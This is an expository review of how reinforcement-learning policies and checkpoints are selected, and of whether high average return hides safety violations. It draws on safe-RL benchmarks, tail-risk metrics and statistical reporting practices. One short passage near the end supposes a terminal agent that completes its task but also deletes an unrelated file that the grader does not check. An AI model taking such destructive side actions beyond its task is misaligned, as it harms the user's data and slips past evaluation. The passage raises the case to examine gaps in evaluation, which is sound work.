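A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that directly tested whether selection by average return favours dangerous policies, though it may have missed one. To run such an experiment, researchers would train policies from many random seeds, rank them by average return over a few episodes, and then test every policy for long enough to measure its rare failures. If the top-ranked policies failed more often than the others, selection would be favouring risk, but if they failed equally often, it would only be failing to screen risk out.

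Some recent studies come close to showing this. In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to balance on one leg, producing hundreds of checkpoints whose training reward had levelled off. Among these checkpoints, reward had essentially no correlation with how often the robot held a clean stance, without hopping or putting the other foot down. The checkpoint with the highest reward wasn't the best at it. The researchers instead selected a checkpoint by its rate of clean stances on separate validation motions with simulated sensor errors. The selected checkpoint succeeded on 89 of 90 test motions without those errors, and on 61.8% with them. This is good evidence that reward can stop tracking important differences between checkpoints. But the failures were common enough to measure in a modest test, and the reward was measured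 during training rather than in separate selection episodes.

Policies trained from different seeds can differ in similar ways. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robots that learned to insert a peg into a hole. Policies from some seeds turned the peg round by dropping it above the hole and catching it, which worked in simulation but tended to fail on a real robot because it needs precise timing. The researchers chose between seeds by adding random errors to the robot's actions and keeping the policy that succeeded most often. They found that the success rate with these errors correlated well with performance on real hardware. They don't give failure rates for the policies they rejected, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

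In medicine, researchers often can't run a policy before choosing it. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies in which policies learned from past records, and 45 of them evaluated the policies only on such records. Most of the 50 had also grouped the records into regular time intervals. When Frost and colleagues did this with hospital data, averaging the glucose readings in each interval hid many episodes of dangerously low or high glucose. In the same simulator that the 2020 experiment used, evaluation on data grouped into two-hour or four-hour intervals gave the new policies estimated returns 1.5 to 3 times those of the policy that had produced the data. The new policies actually matched that policy or did worse. An engineer who relied on these estimates could choose a policy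 that performed badly on average, whether or not it also had rare failures.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another study of simulated diabetes patients, averages all its results over three seeds, so readers can't tell whether the seed with the highest return was also the safest. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* plots each seed's return against the cost of its worst episodes, but it has only three seeds in most cases, with 100 test episodes for each, and it doesn't choose among the seeds.

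The closest thing to a direct test comes from the insulin experiment, where Fox and colleagues picked the best of the three seeds for each patient by their usual procedure, including the filter. The failure rate fell from 0.07% to zero for policies trained from scratch, and from 0.22% to 0.13% for transferred ones. Picking the best seed seems to have helped, but the counts are tiny. Six failures became none and 20 became four, in a third as many episodes. If the choice of seed had no effect on safety, results at least this good would still occur about 9% and 15% of the time, respectively. The filter had also already removed the checkpoints with visible problems, so the result is weak evidence about choosing on the average alone.

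Nobody seems to have run the full experiment, and a likely reason is the computing time it would take. The reference test for the 50 humanoid checkpoints took 8 million episodes and 231 days of processor time, and it covered only one task.

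## Do the highest-scoring policies in safe-RL benchmarks break the safety limits?

The highest-scoring policies often break the safety limits, but not always. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) trains agents to stay within safety limits while they learn a task, and its researchers usually publish both a return and a safety score for each algorithm. On several tasks, the algorithm with the highest average return breaks the limit while a lower-scoring one stays within it. On others, the top scorer is safe, or every algorithm breaks the limit.

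Most of these results compare algorithms, each averaged over a few seeds, so they can't replace the missing experiment on a pool of policies. But they show how often ranking by return differs from ranking by safety when researchers measure both.

### Separating cost from reward

In a safe-RL benchmark, the simulator produces two numbers after each action. The reward measures progress on the task, as usual. The *cost* measures harm. It is typically 1 for a step on which the robot touches a fragile object or enters a forbidden area, and 0 otherwise. An episode's cost $C$ is the sum over its steps. The designer sets a *cost budget* $d$, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest average return among those that keep their average cost within the budget:

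$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued for this separation in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A designer who subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward has to choose the size of the penalty before training, without knowing what behaviour it will produce. With a separate limit on harm, the designer can state directly how much is acceptable.

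Many safe-RL algorithms still use a penalty but adjust it during training. These *Lagrangian* methods maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d),$$

and they raise the multiplier $\lambda$ while the average cost is over budget and lower it when the average is under. The adjustment depends only on the average, so it treats two policies with the same average cost alike, even if one of them has much worse episodes.

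Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, the same as that of a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode. Both averages are well within a limit of 25, but the first policy's cost is four times the limit in one episode out of ten.

CVaR separates them. For costs, where high values are the bad ones, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes is

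$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes stay at or below. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 test episodes, the estimate is simply the average of the ten costliest. It is 100 for the uneven policy and 10 for the steady one.

The average cost does put some limits on the worst tenth. Costs are never negative, so the worst episodes can't account for more than the whole total, and

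$$\mathbb{E}[C] \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

A policy with an average cost of 25 can therefore have a worst-tenth cost anywhere from 25 to 250. An engineer who knew only the average would need it to be 2.5 or less to be sure that the worst-tenth cost was within a budget of 25.

### The original Safety Gym result

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The robot can be a simple one that slides and turns on a flat floor, a car or a four-legged walker, and the layout changes in every episode. The researchers trained five algorithms, with three seeds each, on the 18 tasks that include unsafe elements. For the algorithms that used a safety limit, they set it at 25 per 1,000-step episode.

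PPO and TRPO received no information about cost. Lagrangian PPO, Lagrangian TRPO, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update, were designed to keep cost within the budget. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO's results equal 1.

| Algorithm | Return | Average cost above the budget |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
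| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |

An engineer who ranked these algorithms by return would choose the one that exceeded the limit by the most. This is unsurprising, because a detour around a hazard takes time and PPO and TRPO weren't rewarded for making one. Ray and colleagues instead rank every agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that stays within it, regardless of return.

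On some groups of tasks, higher return was less closely tied to higher cost. With the simplest robot, CPO matched PPO's return with about a third of its excess cost, which means that much of PPO's unsafe behaviour did not increase its return. With the four-legged robot, TRPO had a lower return than PPO and about 50% more excess cost. The two Lagrangian methods stayed within the budget there mainly because they failed at the task, with returns of 0% and 5% of PPO's.

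### When every algorithm has a budget

Comparing only algorithms that are meant to respect the budget is a harder test. Tetteh and Fleming did this in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (October 2026), using tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They ran the final policy from each training run for 100 new episodes without random exploratory moves, then compared its average cost and its worst-tenth cost with a budget of 25.

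In PointGoal1, a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. The researchers tested five algorithms, with three or four training runs each. All five, including FOCOPS and SAC-Lagrangian, try to limit the average cost.

| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost | Worst-tenth cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
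| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

The three algorithms with the highest returns all had average costs about twice the limit, so an engineer could see the violations without CVaR. CVaR is more useful for CPO, which met the limit on average but whose costliest tenth of episodes averaged 139. Those episodes accounted for nearly three quarters of its total cost.

Ranking by return didn't favour the policies with the worst tails in these results. TRPO-Lagrangian had the highest return and the lowest worst-tenth cost, while PPO-Lagrangian had less than half the return and twice the worst-tenth cost. Tetteh and Fleming tested two algorithms on each of two harder navigation tasks, PointGoal2 and PointButton1. On both tasks, the algorithm with the higher return had the lower worst-tenth cost, but all of them were between 10 and 18 times over budget in the worst tenth.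 An engineer choosing from these results would have deployed an unsafe policy on all three tasks, whether or not they picked the highest return.

Stronger penalties didn't produce a safe alternative. The researchers measured 17 configurations on PointGoal1, including one with no constraint and others that penalised the worst episodes directly. As the penalties grew, returns fell towards zero, while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130.

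Policies on the running tasks could be safe and still score well. In these tasks, a robot gets a cost of 1 for every step in which it exceeds a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming compared SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with their own controller, OQ-SAC, which penalises actions it predicts will have high costs in bad cases. They called a method safe only if its worst-tenth cost was within budget for every seed.

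| Task | Highest average return | Its worst-tenth cost | Best method that was safe on every seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SAC-Lagrangian, 3,255 | 597 | OQ-SAC, 2,868 (cost 0) |
| Hopper | SAC-Lagrangian, 1,164 | 97 | OQ-SAC, 877 (cost 1.0) |
| Ant | SAC-Lagrangian, 2,909 | 6.1 | SAC-Lagrangian, 2,909 |
| Walker2d | OQ-SAC, 1,617 | 10.7 | SAC-Lagrangian, 1,273 (cost 6.8) |

On HalfCheetah, ranking by return clearly picks the wrong method. PPO-Lagrangian also had a higher return (3,146) than OQ-SAC, but its worst-tenth cost was 581. On Ant, a safe method had the highest return. Walker2d is borderline because OQ-SAC was over budget on only one of five seeds, with a worst-tenth cost of 28.3.

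The Hopper result depends on which variants are compared. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised average predicted cost had a return of 1,246, higher than SAC-Lagrangian's, and was safe on all three seeds. PPO-Lagrangian with a training budget of 5 instead of 25 had a return of 1,319 and no cost in its worst tenth, though on a single seed. Safe policies on Hopper evidently don't have to score lower than unsafe ones.

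OQ-SAC trained for only half as long as the other methods on HalfCheetah, but longer training probably wouldn't have changed the order. Two variants of it trained for the full length and reached returns of only 2,948 and 2,908.

#### What the averages imply about single seeds

SAC-Lagrangian's return of 3,255 on HalfCheetah is an average over three very different policies. The standard deviation across seeds was 2,757, so at least one policy must have scored above about 5,200 and at least one below about 1,310.

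The costs were just as uneven, with a mean of 597 and a standard deviation of 425. A 1,000-step episode on this task can't have a cost above 1,000, so one seed must have had a worst-tenth cost of about 10 or less, and the other two must have been at roughly 780 or more. One of the three policies was therefore safe in its worst tenth.

The policy that scored above 5,200 was almost certainly not the safe one. Every safe method in the paper's HalfCheetah tests had an average return below 3,000, presumably because the speed limit also limits how far the robot can run. If so, an engineer who kept the seed with the highest return would have deployed a policy that broke the speed limit for most of its worst episodes, although a safe policy was available. This kind of selection matters for deployment, but the example involves three seeds on one task, and the failures were so frequent that a handful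 of episodes would have revealed them.

#### Did the unsafe episodes earn more?

Tetteh and Fleming trained one OQ-SAC policy on PointGoal1 for each number of hazards they tested. Their results allow a rough check of whether unsafe behaviour raised the return on that task.

| Hazards | Average return | Episodes within budget | Worst-tenth cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
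| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With one, four or eight hazards, unsafe episodes had about the same return as safe ones. With eight hazards, for example, the episodes within budget averaged 27.7 and the rest must have averaged about 26.3. Average return stayed near 27 while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes more than quadrupled, so return was almost no guide to safety. With 16 hazards, return favoured unsafe behaviour, as unsafe episodes averaged about 10 and safe ones 4.9.

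The policy with two hazards stayed within budget more often than any other, but its worst-tenth cost was nearly three times that of the policy with one hazard. A five-episode test would have a 73% chance of including no episode over budget. These results are only suggestive because they come from single training runs and compare episodes of one policy rather than rival policies.

Tetteh and Fleming propose that policies can stay safe even in their worst episodes when episodes that are both safe and high-scoring are common. On HalfCheetah, all 200 episodes of one OQ-SAC policy were within the safety limit, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, 7% of episodes were within the limit. The results fit this explanation, but every task with a safe method was a running task and every task without one was a navigation task, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible.

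#### A worst tenth is not a rare catastrophe

The worst-tenth cost is a poor measure of events as rare as the locked knee. Suppose a running robot stays within the speed limit in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and exceeds it on all 1,000 steps of the remaining one. That episode has the highest possible cost, 1,000, but it makes up only a hundredth of the worst tenth of episodes. The true worst-tenth cost is therefore 10, and the robot passes with a budget of 25.

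The cost can understate severe harm. A collision that wrecks the robot in a single step would normally have a cost of 1, while 25 steps slightly above the speed limit use up the whole budget. Such benchmarks mostly measure frequent, mild violations, so their results are good evidence that return and safety can diverge, but weaker evidence about catastrophes.

### One long violation or many short ones

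An episode's total cost also doesn't show whether the unsafe steps came one at a time or all together. A robot that clips the edge of a forbidden area 20 times may be less dangerous than one that spends 20 steps in the middle of it. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, introduced a metric for this, the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). For each batch $D$ of training episodes, it takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, $d_\tau$, divides it by the episode's length $l_\tau$ and keeps the largest result. It then averages over batches:

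$$\mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau}{l_\tau}\right].$$

The researchers calculated EMCC separately for each third of training and reported the average over the worst tenth of batches. On PointCircle1, a task with forbidden areas, SAC-Lagrangian's final policies had an average cost of 182, compared with 75 for TRPO-Lagrangian. But in the last third of training, SAC-Lagrangian's EMCC was 0.21 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.58, so SAC-Lagrangian's violations seem to have been more numerous but shorter.

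Part of that gap may come from how the algorithms collect data. TRPO-Lagrangian ran 20 episodes per batch on this task and SAC-Lagrangian ran one, and the largest of 20 values will usually be higher than a single value. The metric can also be low for a clearly unsafe policy. In a small test environment with 50-step episodes, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden region, incurring a cost of 9 when the limit was 5. Its EMCC late in training was the lowest of the five algorithms, at about 0.18, which is the value nine unsafe steps in a row would give. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost.

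EMCC describes training, so it can't tell an engineer how a finished policy will behave. For that, the researchers measured return and cost over ten episodes per seed after training, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The algorithm with the highest return exceeded the budget of 25 on all three:

| Task | Highest return | Its average cost | Best return within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | SAC-Lagrangian, 57.5 | 182 | CPO, 35.5 (cost 13) |
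| PointGoal1 | SAC-LB, 26.4 | 65 | none |
| Hopper | SAC-Lagrangian, 1,218 | 265 | TRPO-Lagrangian, 868 (cost 15) |

SAC-LB is a version of SAC that uses a smooth barrier instead of an adjustable multiplier. On two of the three tasks, someone choosing by return would have rejected an algorithm that met the average budget.

However, the ranking of algorithms differed between studies. On PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average return of −1.6 in Eckel and colleagues' tests and 25.7 in Tetteh and Fleming's, where it ranked first. Differences in implementation and settings can evidently change which algorithm scores highest, so neither table is a reliable guide to how an algorithm will perform elsewhere.

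### Choosing training data by return

Some engineers can't let an agent practise by trial and error, so they train it on recorded episodes and may use return to choose which ones it should imitate. They are selecting data rather than policies, but they face a similar question about whether high-return episodes tend to be unsafe.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, tested this on 15 tasks from a benchmark of recorded episodes. Five were running tasks with a cost budget of 20, and ten were navigation tasks with a budget of 25. For each task, they counted the recorded episodes that were within budget, selected that many episodes by various rules, and trained policies to imitate the selected episodes. They called a policy safe if its average cost was within budget.

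| Episodes to imitate | Tasks with safe policies, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Highest returns | 0 |
| Random choice | 1 |
| Lowest returns | 8 |
| All episodes that were within budget | 12 |

Choosing episodes for high return was unsafe on every task, but choosing them at random was unsafe on 14, so most of the danger was already in the recordings. The lowest-return episodes give better evidence that high returns and high costs went together on many of these tasks. Imitating them was safe on seven more tasks than imitating random episodes, whereas the two should have been about equally unsafe if return had nothing to do with cost.

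On four of the five running tasks, by contrast, policies that imitated the lowest-return episodes were severely unsafe, even though those episodes had low costs. An agent that imitates poor runs can make mistakes that don't appear in the recordings, so a low return doesn't guarantee safety either.

The correlation between return and cost varied by task. Haroon and Fleming trained a scoring model to recognise safe episodes, and its scores fell as cost rose on every task, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.93. The more closely return and cost rose together in a task, the more strongly the safety score fell as return rose. This pattern had a correlation of 0.72 across tasks, which is not the correlation between return and cost within a task.

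Selecting episodes by return was much safer once most of the unsafe ones were gone. On four tasks, a statistical check on 200 labelled episodes confirmed that at most a quarter of the selection was over budget. The researchers then kept only the half with the highest returns, and the resulting policies stayed within budget. On Hopper, where the selection failed the check, the same step raised the policy's average cost to 82, about four times the budget.

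Even the safer policies often exceeded the budget in individual episodes. Across all 15 tasks, Haroon and Fleming found that at most 22% of their filtered policies' episodes went over budget, compared with 63% for policies that imitated everything.

### Ten episodes to choose, a thousand to test

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) used a procedure much closer to the engineer's. They trained eight methods with ten seeds each, picked one checkpoint per seed using ten-episode evaluations, and tested each chosen checkpoint for 1,000 episodes. They don't specify whether they ranked the checkpoints by return, safety or both, so the experiment measures how policies chosen from ten-episode evaluations behaved, but it doesn't show that choosing by average return caused any safety violations.

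Both tasks give the agent a reason to break the limit, because they reward it for following a path closely even where the path is forbidden. A wheeled robot has to follow a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to either side, but its lane extends only 1.8 metres. A drone has to fly a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a ceiling.

The table lists the seven methods Yun and colleagues used for comparison. For each, it gives the share of the 10,000 test episodes in which the robot never broke a limit, and the farthest it went outside the lane or above the ceiling.

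| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: largest violation | Ceiling: safe episodes | Ceiling: largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, small penalty | 1.8% | 8.12 m | 47.3% | 0.62 m |
| SAC, large penalty | 100% | none | 99.9% | 0.004 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 1.03 m | 58.6% | 1.79 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 76.94 m | 70.0% | 2.41 m |
| Action filter (CBF-RL) | 100% | none | 100% | none |
| Recovery shield (MPS) | 97.8% | 0.67 m | 100% | none |
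| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup | 100% | none | 100% | none |

CBF-RL changes any action that violates a mathematical safety condition. MPS predicts whether the robot could still recover after an action, and switches to a recovery policy if not. PS2-RL, the researchers' own method, has a final layer that replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that keeps a safe way back.

Most of the failures were far too common to miss. For CPO, SAC-Lagrangian and SAC with a small penalty, the worst seed broke the limit in all 1,000 test episodes on both tasks. Ten selection episodes would almost certainly have included violations. Either those runs contained no safe checkpoint, or the selection rule gave too little weight to the violations, as probably happened in the insulin experiment.

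Two methods failed so rarely that ten selection episodes would usually miss the failures. A recovery-shield policy that failed in 2.2% of lane episodes would complete all ten without a failure 80% of the time. With a large penalty, SAC's worst seed on the ceiling task failed in two of 1,000 episodes, and ten episodes would miss those failures 98% of the time. But the drone went at most four millimetres above the ceiling, so this was a rare violation rather than a catastrophe.

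The highest-scoring method on the drone task was also safe, never exceeding the ceiling in 10,000 episodes. This was the main version of PS2-RL, which learns its backup policy. Its typical position error was 0.59 metres, compared with 1.00 for the next best method. On the lane task, it strayed from the path by 0.53 metres, about the same as SAC-Lagrangian's 0.52, but SAC-Lagrangian left the safe area in 70% of episodes.

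PS2-RL's safety comes from the layer that corrects its actions. When Yun and colleagues removed this layer from the drone policy with the best tracking, the drone exceeded its ceiling limit in all 1,000 episodes, and its position error rose from 0.50 to 0.84 metres. With the layer, they can prove that the policy stays within the limits if the equations of motion are accurate and the robot starts from a state where the backup policy works. The test episodes alone would be weaker evidence, because a policy that completes 1,000 episodes without a violation could still have a failure rate of about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, three times that of the locked knee.

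## What do published results say about selection, and what do they leave out?

Most published results describe an algorithm's average performance over a few training runs. They often leave out the information a reader needs to judge one selected policy, such as how many candidates the researchers had, how many episodes they used to compare them, and what happened in the worst episode. Some papers report only their best runs or the highest point of a learning curve, which makes an algorithm look better than it usually is. Statistical methods introduced in 2021 made comparisons between algorithms more reliable, but the recommended average leaves out the worst quarter of runs.

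### Few runs, and sometimes only the best ones

Every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed in 2017 used five random seeds or fewer, as did their own paper. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer repeated the criticism that papers used too few seeds and added that some averaged only their best-performing runs.

Suppose an engineer trains ten robots and reports the average of the best five. If scores are normally distributed, that figure will typically be about 0.74 standard deviations above the average of all ten. If the standard deviation between seeds is 40% of the mean, the algorithm will look about 30% better than it is. Readers also won't learn about any run that failed.

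Even honestly reported averages of five runs can mislead. Colas and colleagues compared two equally good algorithms on HalfCheetah, with five seeds each, and scored each run by its last 100 evaluation episodes. A t-test gave p = 0.031, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 259 to 1,564 points. Most researchers would have concluded from these results that one algorithm was better.

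Too few seeds can also hide a real difference. The chance that a test detects a difference of a given size is its *statistical power*. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\varepsilon$ between two algorithms at the usual 5% significance level, each algorithm needs roughly

$$N \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

seeds, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. A difference as large as $\sigma$ takes about 16 seeds, and one half as large takes about 63. With five seeds per algorithm, the chance of detecting a difference as large as $\sigma$ is only about 29%.

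Researchers use few seeds mainly because each training run takes so much computing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that 3 to 10 runs were usual. They noted that five runs on each of about 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

The number of training runs still varies widely between papers. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports one run for each version of a robot controller. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses three seeds for each setup. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses five for each safe-RL algorithm, and *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) uses ten for each simulated robot task. These papers show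 that a result published in 2026 can still depend on a single training run, though four papers are too few to represent the field.

### The peak of a learning curve

Researchers can also inflate a result by reporting the best score an algorithm reached during training. Agarwal and colleagues found examples on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which each agent gets only two to three hours of play. The published score of one algorithm, CURL, was the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm, DER, the same way, it did far better than CURL, which had appeared to beat it.

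Another algorithm, SUNRISE, had eight hyperparameter settings, and its published result used the best one for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this with DER by adding a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect on training. Picking the best of its eight settings for each game reproduced much of SUNRISE's lead. The settings' results differed only by chance, so the gain from picking among them is an example of the winner's curse.

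Engineers do train several policies and keep the best, which is one defence of reporting the best run. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the algorithm under test is then "train ten and keep the best", and that one winner is a single sample of its output. A researcher would have to repeat the whole procedure to measure it properly, for example by training five separate groups of ten policies and testing each group's winner on new episodes.

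### The 2021 reform

Agarwal and colleagues wanted comparisons to be reliable even when researchers can do only a few runs. To find out how much small samples vary, they trained several algorithms 100 times on each Atari 100k game, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs. They found that the usual summary, the median score across games, needed closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

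They recommend publishing an interval instead of a single number. A program draws a new set of runs for each task from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the overall score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these scores form the interval. This method, the *stratified bootstrap*, works with few runs because it combines all the tasks. Three runs on each of 26 games, for example, provide 78 scores. For a single game, even 30 runs were often too few for a reliable interval. The method also can't reveal a kind of failure that didn't occur in any of the original runs.

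They also recommend a *performance profile*, a curve that shows what share of runs scored above each possible level $\tau$:

$$\text{share}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of runs with a score above } \tau}{\text{number of runs}},$$

where both counts cover all the tasks together, with the same number of runs on each. Every run counts equally, so a failed run lowers the curve.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the interquartile mean (IQM) as a single summary number. The researcher sorts the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The IQM varies less between sets of runs than the median does, and a few extreme scores can't dominate it as they can the mean.

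### Eight runs, one of which collapses

Suppose a researcher trains walking robots with two algorithms, eight runs each. One of algorithm X's runs collapses, and its robot can barely stand.

| Algorithm | Scores of the eight runs | Mean | IQM | Mean of worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20, 290, 295, 298, 300, 302, 305, 310 | 265 | 299 | 155 |
| Y | 280, 284, 286, 288, 290, 292, 295, 297 | 289 | 289 | 282 |

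Y has the higher mean, but X has the higher IQM, because X's robots are usually better and the IQM ignores the collapsed one.

If X collapses in one run out of eight on average, a new set of eight runs will have no collapse 34% of the time, one 39% of the time and two 20% of the time. X's mean in those cases will be about 300, 265 and 230, so which algorithm wins will depend mostly on how many runs happen to collapse. The IQM will stay close to 300 in all three cases because it discards the two lowest scores, so it is a good way to compare how the algorithms do in a typical run.

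However, X's IQM would be the same if the collapsed run had scored 280 or −10,000 instead of 20. An engineer who can train only one robot would want to know that she has a one in eight chance of getting a useless one. If she trains eight and keeps the best, the collapse matters less, because she will see it and discard that robot.

Discarding low scores is more dangerous when they come from rare catastrophes. Suppose an algorithm always produces robots like policy B, whose knee locks once in a thousand episodes, and a researcher tests eight of them for 100 episodes each. In about 55% of such experiments, at least one robot has a catastrophe, which lowers its average from about 105 to about 4. But the IQM drops the two lowest averages, so it is still about 105 in about 97% of experiments, including most of those with a catastrophe.

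The reform includes tools that would reveal the failure. In the example with X and Y, the performance profile shows that only seven of X's eight runs scored above 100, compared with all of Y's. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the mean of the worst quarter of runs as an extra measure, which clearly shows X's problem. This measure is like CVaR, but calculated over runs instead of episodes.

Papers that use only the IQM lose this information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it as the main measure, with confidence intervals, because unusually high scores can inflate a mean. That is a good reason to discard the top quarter of scores, but the IQM also discards the bottom quarter. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the IQM separately at each point in training, so a run that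 does well at first and then collapses can count towards the early part of the learning curve and be excluded from the rest.

These tools were meant to compare algorithms, not to certify a policy. Agarwal and colleagues don't present a high IQM as evidence of safety. They write that no single measure is enough, and they published their own individual runs. In *RLiable*, their plain-language account of the work, Agarwal and Castro (2022) again ask researchers to publish the results of all runs. The problem arises when a paper gives only the IQM and an engineer uses it to decide what to deploy.

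### Safety results with and without the extremes

Leaving out extreme results is harder to justify when safety is the subject. The *Case Study* for OmniSafe, a software library of safe-RL algorithms, compares several of them. One of its measures is the largest violation of the safety limit. But its plots, which cover five seeds, exclude data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the largest violation in a plot may be smaller than the largest in the data.

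The filter probably makes the plots easier to read, and the data come from training, when agents often behave erratically. But a filter like this would almost always remove a rare catastrophe. If a knee locks in one of 1,000 episodes of policy B, that episode's return of −10,000 is about 32 standard deviations from the mean.

Wagner and colleagues report safety in a more useful way. Besides average return and cost, they give the share of episodes without a violation and a "safe reward", which is the average return with every unsafe episode counted as zero. On Hopper, an algorithm called CUP had the highest return, 1,400, but 28% of its episodes included a violation, even though its average cost was only 0.43. CPO had a return of 880 and no violations.

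Safe reward can also change the ranking. On PointGoal2, CUP had the highest average return, 7.2, compared with 2.4 for the researchers' own method, SB-TRPO. But CUP broke the limit in 85% of episodes, so its safe reward was 0.95, below SB-TRPO's 1.6.

These measures work best for frequent violations, since a rare one can barely change the average. Scoring policy B's catastrophe as zero would lower its average by only about 0.1 points. Wagner and colleagues average return and cost over the last 50 training episodes of each run. If their safety figures cover the same episodes, CPO's perfect record on Hopper is based on only 250 episodes, and its true failure rate could be as high as 1.2%.

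### How researchers choose checkpoints now

One current way to choose a checkpoint for a language-model agent is to keep the one with the highest validation success. In *Credit Where It Matters*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. They chose each method's checkpoint using 54 to 65 tasks held out of training, then tested it on a separate benchmark. The separate test matters because the validation sets were small. If a checkpoint solves half of 54 tasks with one attempt at each, its success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so luck could easily decide which checkpoint scores highest.

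In one setting, Li and colleagues' method solved 25.2% of the benchmark tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point across three tests of the same checkpoint. They explain that measuring the variation between trained policies would take separate training runs.

The score also leaves out some kinds of harm. An automatic check passes or fails each attempt by examining the result. If an agent completed its task but also deleted an unrelated file that the check doesn't cover, the attempt would still pass, and the damage wouldn't affect the choice of checkpoint or the final score.

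Ding and colleagues trained robot controllers on partly covered camera images, to make the controllers less dependent on familiar surroundings, and used the last checkpoint with no selection. This avoids picking a lucky checkpoint, though the last one may happen to be bad. Their confidence intervals cover variation between tasks but not between training runs. In simulated rooms with unfamiliar backgrounds, the best version raised the success rate from 7.6% to 58.1%, which is probably too large a gain to come from a lucky seed. Two other versions scored 53.4% and 50.6%, a gap that could easily disappear in a second training run.

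According to Nguyen and colleagues, people commonly deploy the last checkpoint of a language model too. They propose choosing the checkpoint that does best on hard questions. Their program takes the training questions from the steps just before each checkpoint and ranks them by how uncertain the model was about its answers. It then averages the rewards on the most uncertain few per cent. This needs no extra test runs because the training program has already computed the uncertainties and rewards.

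They tested the method on three small models and four mathematics benchmarks. With one of their training sets, the checkpoint it selected scored higher than the last checkpoint in 8 of 12 comparisons, and higher than the one selected by validation reward in 8 of 12, with one tie. Many of the gaps were smaller than the spread across the three seeds, so the evidence for the method is modest. Hard questions also aren't the same as dangerous ones, and a model can be confident when it makes a harmful mistake.

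Robot researchers often can't test every checkpoint on a real robot, so some choose the one whose actions differ least, on average, from recordings of successful episodes. Kim and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this method with two imaginary policies. One copies the recording almost perfectly but makes a single large mistake and breaks a cup, while the other makes small errors throughout and finishes the task. The first can still have the lower average error because its many other actions are so accurate.

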